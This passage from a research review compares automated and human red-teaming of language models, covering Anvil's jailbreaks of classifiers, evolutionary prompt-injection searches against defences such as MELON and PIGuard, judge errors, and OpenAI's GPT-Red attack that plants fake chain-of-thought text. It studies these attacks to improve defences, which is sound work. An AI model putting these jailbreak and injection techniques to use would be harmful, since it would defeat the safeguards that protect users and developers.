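Comparing elapsed time favours Anvil because its sessions run in parallel, so its 24 to 48 hours could contain far more than 430 hours of work. Elapsed time is still what matters to a company that has hours or days to test a model before release. Skill is better compared over an equal number of requests, and Anvil's biological jailbreaks were also more severe on average than the human ones on that basis.

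The experts needed 235 times as many requests as Anvil to get a first leak, but this ratio is much less reliable because it rests on one event for each side. If every request had a constant, independent chance of success, a 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 6 to about 9,000. Better evidence of Anvil's efficiency is that it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had used as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak. The experts sent about two million requests in total, so they were presumably running scripts too, which would make this a comparison between two kinds of automation. The two sides' worst leaks were about equally severe.

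Anvil probably had better access than the outside testers. It can probe the classifier's scores, which an attacker can use to judge whether a failed attempt came close, and it is unclear whether the outside testers could see them. Anvil also runs on a version of Claude without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic switched those safeguards on, they blocked 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outsider using the commercial version of Claude would therefore get very little of this help.

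In the cyberattack tests, Anthropic required the protected target model to carry out every step itself. Nine of the experts' 11 successes broke this rule because the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the code. The rule makes sense for testing one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could use more than one model. Without the rule, the experts succeeded in half of the combinations they tried.

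The comparison of strategies is the most relevant one for judging variety. Researchers sampled the human and automated attacks on the biological classifiers and had Claude sort them into 54 types of strategy. Thirty types appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample, and 6 only in Anvil's. Anvil scored higher on average in 21 of the 30 shared types, and the 6 types only it used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 only humans used. Anvil's attacks were therefore more effective but less varied, covering 36 types to the humans' 48, and some of its strategies may have come from the researchers' opening suggestions. A different sample, or a different way of defining the types, could change these counts.

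#### Limits of human testing and fixed tests

Human testing can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported over 1,700 hours of red-teaming against a new version of Anthropic's classifiers. No attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Later that year, Anvil found three templates that worked across several biological questions with little adjustment and did better than the two best templates people had submitted in the latest bounty. These results are compatible, since the classifiers may have changed and the January standard was very strict. But the lack of a complete success in January mainly shows the limits of what those testers could find.

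Anthropic has used Anvil to compare successive versions of a classifier meant to stop users from extracting hidden reasoning. In a static test that replayed fixed attacks, the share that got past the classifier fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a 79-fold improvement. The improvement was far smaller against Anvil, which could change its attacks in response to the classifier. The number of requests needed before half of Anvil's sessions achieved a substantial leak rose about threefold, from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Claude Fable 5.1. The two measures use different units, but the contrast resembles the one Samvelyan and colleagues found between held-out attacks and a new search.

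Anthropic also found that, in real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Few of the other company results include evidence from actual attackers. But Anthropic made several other improvements in the same period and doesn't attribute the whole decline to Anvil. Real users may also have stopped sooner than Anvil, which needed a few thousand requests to get past the improved classifier on Fable 5.1 in half of its sessions.

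## Where evolved populations miss new kinds of attack

Anvil found stronger jailbreaks than human testers did, but it used fewer types of strategy. Evolved populations may have the same weakness. They are good at improving attacks that somebody already knows about, and it is less clear that they invent any. The answer depends partly on what counts as new, and an attack can be new in at least three ways:

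- A *new wording* uses a known tactic in different words, such as a role-play prompt with a different story.
- A *new combination* joins known tactics, or applies one to a new subject. Role play and an encoding in the same prompt would be an example.
- A *new kind* of attack exploits a weakness that no known tactic exploits.

A defender that has learned to recognise a tactic should resist new wordings of it and may resist new combinations of known tactics, but it has not been trained against new kinds of tactic.

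An attack may also be new only to one defender or new to everyone. For training, the attack only needs to be new to the defender. A claim that a search *discovers* kinds of attack requires a comparison with all previously published attacks, and few studies include one. Self-BLEU and embedding distance, the usual measures of variety, can't replace this comparison because both improve when an old trick is reworded or applied to a new topic.

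### Old tactics against new defences

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest test of attacks found by search, against 12 published defences of four types: special prompts, adversarial fine-tuning, separate filters, and checks based on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. For each defence, they chose the attacks they expected to work best, drawing on reinforcement learning, gradient methods, evolutionary search and a public competition with over 500 participants.

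The evolutionary search was used for most of the prompt injections. It used a version of MAP-Elites whose cells were defined by ranges of length and diversity rather than by a list of tactics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new injections after reading earlier attempts and the target's responses, and a critic model scored the results from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 test cases from AgentDojo. The table compares it with AgentDojo's standard attack template on two models, each tested alone and then with another defence added.

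| Added defence | Meta-SecAlign, template | Meta-SecAlign, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 96% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the untrusted text) | 1% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 4% | 99% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 4% | 95% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 64% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 84% | 0% | 71% |

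Retries account for some of the gap, because the search had hundreds of tries and the template had one. But when the search succeeded with no added defence, it typically needed only 37 queries against Meta-SecAlign and 58 against GPT-5 Mini.

Two other defences that relied on adversarial fine-tuning, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, did no better than Meta-SecAlign. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning had a 100% success rate against both. The developers of all three defences produced their training attacks with a mixture of hand-written rules and optimisation. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training helped only if the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and then only against that type of attack.

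Despite this success, the search doesn't seem to have produced much that was new. Its attacks used encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats and various disguises, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no "completely new strategy" among them. They call this an impression "at a glance", which is weaker evidence than a systematic sorting of the attacks. If this impression is right, new wordings and combinations were enough to break most of these defences, and we can learn little from those failures about how a defender would cope with a new kind of attack.

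The researchers also tried a simpler evolutionary search that kept all its candidates in one pool. MAP-Elites did better in a few settings, but they concluded that the choice of algorithm probably has no large effect.

#### People against the search

The competition and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

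The search did about as well as a strong individual and clearly worse than a crowd. A crowd benefits from many fresh starts, whereas the search ran once per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of the scenarios. Real reruns would gain less, because some scenarios are harder than others. The comparison also counts successes without comparing tactics, so it doesn't show that people won the remaining nine scenarios by inventing new tactics.

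### Tactics without a cell

The most obvious limit on an archive like Rainbow Teaming's is its grid, whose features and categories are fixed in advance. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later versions could discover features and categories automatically.

The search can find a tactic that isn't on its list of attack styles, but may then lose it. Suppose the mutator produces an unlisted tactic while trying to write a prompt with misspellings. If the target's response is harmful enough, the prompt wins the misspellings cell. If an ordinary misspelled prompt later draws a slightly more harmful response, it replaces the first prompt, and the archive keeps no trace of the new tactic. The first prompt's offspring may not preserve the tactic either, because the mutator rewrites each of them in a listed style and may remove whatever made the parent work. A listed tactic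 has a whole column in which it competes only with other prompts that use the same tactic.

One way to address this problem is to group attacks into species as they appear, though what counts as different then depends on the distance measure. *AutoRed* goes further and drops both the grid and the list of starting instructions. It uses *personas*, descriptions of imaginary people that language models generated from web text. Mistral Large, which follows instructions well and refuses less than most models, writes a harmful instruction from each persona's point of view.

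The researchers first tried a small batch of these instructions on six small models and counted how many models gave an unsafe answer to each. They then trained a verifier to predict that count, from 0 to 6, from the instruction alone, so they didn't have to query the models each time. They sent instructions with low predicted scores back to Mistral Large for rewriting. The final "hard" set has 820 prompts with a predicted score of 6.

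| Prompts | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoRed*, hard set | 82% | 44% | 81% |
| ReNeLLM, an earlier automated method | 75% | 10% | 41% |
| Four collections written by people | 0–3% | 0–1% | 1–7% |

These figures are the share of responses that a single classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled unsafe. The comparison with human prompts is uneven because the hard set contains only prompts that the verifier predicted would work on all six small models, while the human collections were not filtered this way. The main comparison omits Rainbow Teaming. *AutoRed* criticises it for depending on seed instructions, but Samvelyan and colleagues generated the first prompts from scratch in their main safety experiments.

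The researchers also measured how often models recognise a prompt as risky. Six of the eight models did so for fewer than 20% of the hard prompts, compared with at least 76% for every human collection. The hard prompts may hide their purpose well, or many may be fairly mild requests that the classifier treats too strictly. Human ratings of the responses would help to settle how harmful the prompts are.

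Even if all of *AutoRed*'s prompts are harmful, they are probably new mostly in subject. A persona changes who is asking and what they want to know, but needn't change how the request gets past the target's training. *AutoRed* includes a plot of embeddings in which its prompts occupy a different region from other methods' prompts, but new subjects would probably produce that separation even without new tactics.

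#### Attacks that don't fit in one prompt

The format of the population can exclude attacks, as the grid does. If every member is a single prompt, mutation cannproduce an attack that depends on the target's earlier replies. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (Li et al., 2024) found that people who attacked over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, against defences with reported attack success rates below 10% for automated single-turn attacks. The study collected 537 successful conversations.

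That comparison changes both the attacker and the number of turns, so it can't isolate the effect of human ingenuity. An automated attacker that can hold a conversation might have closed much of the gap. People already knew about multi-turn attacks in 2024, so the attacks were new only to defenders trained and tested on single prompts.

### What the rewriting model can think of

The search by Nasr and colleagues was not restricted to a list of tactics, yet it produced nothing that they recognised as new. The more basic limit may be the language model that writes the candidate attacks. Its training data includes a great deal of text about jailbreaks, so the attacks it generates will tend to resemble those described there.

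Evolved populations seem to miss some attacks partly because the mutator lacks information about the defence. MELON, the defence that runs an agent twice, depends on the attacker not knowing how the second run works. Against Llama 3.3 70B with MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the mutator had no information about the defence. When the researchers gave the mutator full details of the method and its code, it quickly found an approach tailored to MELON, and success rose to 95%. The mutator found this approach only after it had that information, though the approach may not count as a new kind of attack.

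#### Evolving the attacking system

Another approach is to evolve the system that writes the attacks, so the search isn't tied to one fixed procedure. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) keeps an archive of complete attacking programs. In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and writes several new programs. The researchers test these on a small set of harmful requests, and only the best one gets a full evaluation and a place in the archive. The programs share a memory of failed prompts, so later programs can avoid repeating them.

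The search started from two existing designs. The stronger one, which the researchers had adapted from a published method, succeeded on 50% of HarmBench requests against Llama 2 7B. The evolved program reached 96% within six generations. The method also reached 98% against Llama 3 8B in four generations and 100% against Qwen3-8B in two. Programs evolved against small open models succeeded on 100% of the requests against GPT-5.1 and 88% against GPT-5.2 without further adjustment. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet they succeeded on 60%, compared with 68% for an earlier multi-turn method.

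These results show high attack success but little invention. By the grades above, the method finds excellent new combinations of known techniques. Yuan and colleagues call the strategies emergent because nobody programmed them into the search, but they trace most of them to published work. In ten generations against Llama 2, the programs used attack templates ten times, a known method of discouraging refusals eight times, and mutation and crossover, which form a small evolutionary search within the evolved program, ten times. The researchers call this reliance on known techniques mode collapse. They attribute it to GPT-5's training on the red-teaming literature and say it prevents the discovery of novel attacks.

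Two ablations suggest how much the search depends on ideas supplied from outside. When the researchers removed the stronger of the two starting designs, the search stopped improving after the second generation, although it still had the same tools and could query the judge. When they replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1, the search failed to match the original result. A better model might therefore get further, but these ablations don't show whether it would invent new tactics or just combine the old ones more skilfully.

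Yuan and colleagues also tried rewarding novelty directly. They defined a program's fitness as the average embedding distance between its successful prompts and their nearest neighbours among earlier successes. The attacks spread out over the generations. But a program can earn this reward by changing the topic of its prompts, so the reward has the same weakness as the distance measures used to define species.

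### When the judge is wrong

Selection favours any attack the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. The clearest example is in the Rainbow Teaming study, where Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that get a model to write insecure code or help with a cyberattack, using a grid of ten attack stages and ten prompt lengths. An automatic evaluation counted every prompt in the final archives as a success, but human experts disagreed.

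| Target | Automatic evaluation | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 100% | 80% |

The 100% figure is hardly surprising, since the search chose its prompts using the same style of evaluation. The judging models were Llama 2 70B and CodeLlama 34B, the two targets with the lowest human scores. Perhaps these models rated their own answers too highly, but they were also the two largest targets, and the experts rated the output of only one run, so the pattern could have another cause.

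If a developer trained the two larger models to refuse every prompt in their archives, about a fifth of the training data would be wasted, because the experts judged that those prompts had not produced anything harmful.

Yuan and colleagues checked their judge against the majority vote of five people on 200 responses. The published rates imply the following counts:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
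|---|---|---|
| People: success | 138 | 10 |
| People: failure | 13 | 39 |

The judge counted 151 successes and people counted 148, so the judge is a good guide to the overall success rate on responses like these. It is less reliable for a search, because it accepted 13 of the 52 failures (25%), and an evolved program can stop as soon as the judge accepts a response. If each failed response had an independent 25% chance of being accepted, a program that never succeeded would still appear to succeed within ten tries 94% of the time. The real effect must be much smaller, since people agreed with 91% of the judge's successes. Many failures are plain refusals that no judge would accept, and a judge tends to accept the same wrong answer either every time or never. But the risk grows with the number of attempts and with the target's resistance, so the judge is least reliable on the robust models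 that developers most want to test.

The ten missed successes may matter more for finding new kinds of attack. A search discards a working attack if the judge doesn't recognise the harm, and a judge is presumably more likely to miss harm in an unfamiliar form. No study described here measures a judge's errors separately for familiar and unfamiliar tactics.

Several checks can limit the damage from a judge's errors. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand after seeing one attacker earn high scores through repetition. Yuan and colleagues rescored their attacks with StrongREJECT, a judge that grades how useful the harmful answer is. The average score on Llama 2 was 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for the best earlier method tested. (This score isn't directly comparable to the 96% success rate, which counts successful attacks rather than grading them.) For code and agents,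 a program can often check whether the attack had its effect, as Pahwa and colleagues did in their experiments. This removes most of the judge's errors, but only for effects that someone thought to check for.

### Shared blind spots and assigned goals

Co-training adds another possible gap, because the attacker and the defender often start from the same model. Both sides in the *CoER* experiments began as Qwen3.5-9B. If that model has never learned about some kind of attack, the attacker is unlikely to propose it, so the defender probably won't practise against it. Saved opponents don't fill this gap, because they all descend from the same model.

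Zhang and colleagues partly avoided the problem by first training their attacker on successful attacks written by two other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0. Still, their final defender resisted its own family of attackers far better than it resisted GPT-5.4. A shared blind spot would produce this gap, but the tasks and attack goals also differed. A cleaner test would run attackers built on several unrelated models against the same defender on the same tasks.

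The goals can also be too narrow. Pahwa and colleagues assign each attacker a type of security flaw from a fixed list and reward it only for finding a flaw of that type. Their defenders improved when the researchers added more applications and more types of flaw, which suggests that the list was a limit. But assigned goals let a program verify success and stop the attackers from all converging on the easiest flaw. An extra category for harms outside the list would keep most of that benefit, but someone would have to confirm those harms.

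### Whether new jailbreaks reuse old skills

Missing new kinds of attack would matter less if they were rare. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (ICLR 2026), Dabas and colleagues argue that most apparently novel jailbreaks recombine earlier ones. They used language models to extract the "skills" described in 32 attack papers from a two-year period, then compressed these into a smaller dictionary of basic skills. They could describe later attacks as combinations of a few earlier skills, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Training a model on varied combinations of these skills also made it more robust to attacks it hadn't seen.

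If this is right, a population that starts with enough different skills could reach most of what attackers will try next, because crossover and mutation recombine what is already there. That would also explain why a poor starting archive did so much harm in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

The evidence falls short of the hypothesis because describing an attack as a combination of old skills after seeing it is much easier than producing it beforehand. If the dictionary has an entry as general as "pretend to be someone the model trusts", almost any deception will fit it. The training result is more persuasive because it shows whether a defender resists unseen attacks. But those attacks had already been published by the time of the study, and researchers who publish jailbreaks tend to build on one another's work.

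### The fake chain-of-thought attack

The best candidate for a new kind of attack found by a machine comes from OpenAI. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. According to *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's attacker learned to plant text that the target mistakes for its own reasoning, so the target acts on a conclusion it never reached. This attack appeared only late in training, after simpler attempts to override the target's instructions became less effective.

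In OpenAI's test of this attack, the success rate fell from 94.8% against GPT-5.1 to 4.1% against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 had already received substantial training on which sources of instructions to trust, so the attack exploited something that this training had missed. The drop shows that a developer can largely close such a gap once it has a supply of examples, but not that GPT-5.6 would resist a kind of attack not yet discovered.

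#### Who found it first

OpenAI's researchers told the press that they had not seen the attack before. After MIT Technology Review published *Meet GPT-Red*, a second team told the magazine that it had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time. The team's work was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first mentioned theirs in a blog post. It also updated its paper to acknowledge the concurrent work and describe the attack as "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it.

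The dates don't settle who found the attack first, because OpenAI compared its own private discovery with the other team's first public mention, and that team must have found the attack before writing about it. For judging what automated search can do, it matters more whether GPT-Red found the attack independently. If it did so without seeing any example, as OpenAI maintains, then a trained attacker can find an attack that hasn't been published. But people also found this one, on a much smaller budget, so it isn't an example of a machine finding something human red-teamers couldn't.

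#### Whether it was a new kind

One can also argue that the attack is a form of impersonation, which is a known tactic. The attackers that Nasr and colleagues trained against StruQ and similar defences often succeeded by impersonating system messages, the instructions that a developer gives a model. On this view, the attack uses the same tactic but imitates the model's own reasoning instead, and *Adversarial Déjà Vu* would presumably classify it that way.

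The defender's behaviour is a better guide to whether an attack is new than the attack's similarity to earlier ones. A model that has learned to distrust fake system messages should resist a mere variation on them at least fairly often, but this attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 almost every time. It seems reasonable to call it a new kind of attack for the defenders of that period, even if its similarity to earlier attacks is easy to see afterwards.

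GPT-Red is less useful as evidence for evolved populations because, although it trained against a varied population of defenders, it was a single attacker that used reinforcement learning, with no archive, mutation or crossover. OpenAI hasn't reported whether an attacker trained against a single defender would also have found the attack. The attack's late appearance suggests that pressure from improving defenders helped, which supports co-training with or without a population.

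People still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, so OpenAI also gives it attacks that people have invented and has it look for all the variations, according to MIT Technology Review. The variations on each new kind of attack give a defender the new wordings and combinations it needs to train on.
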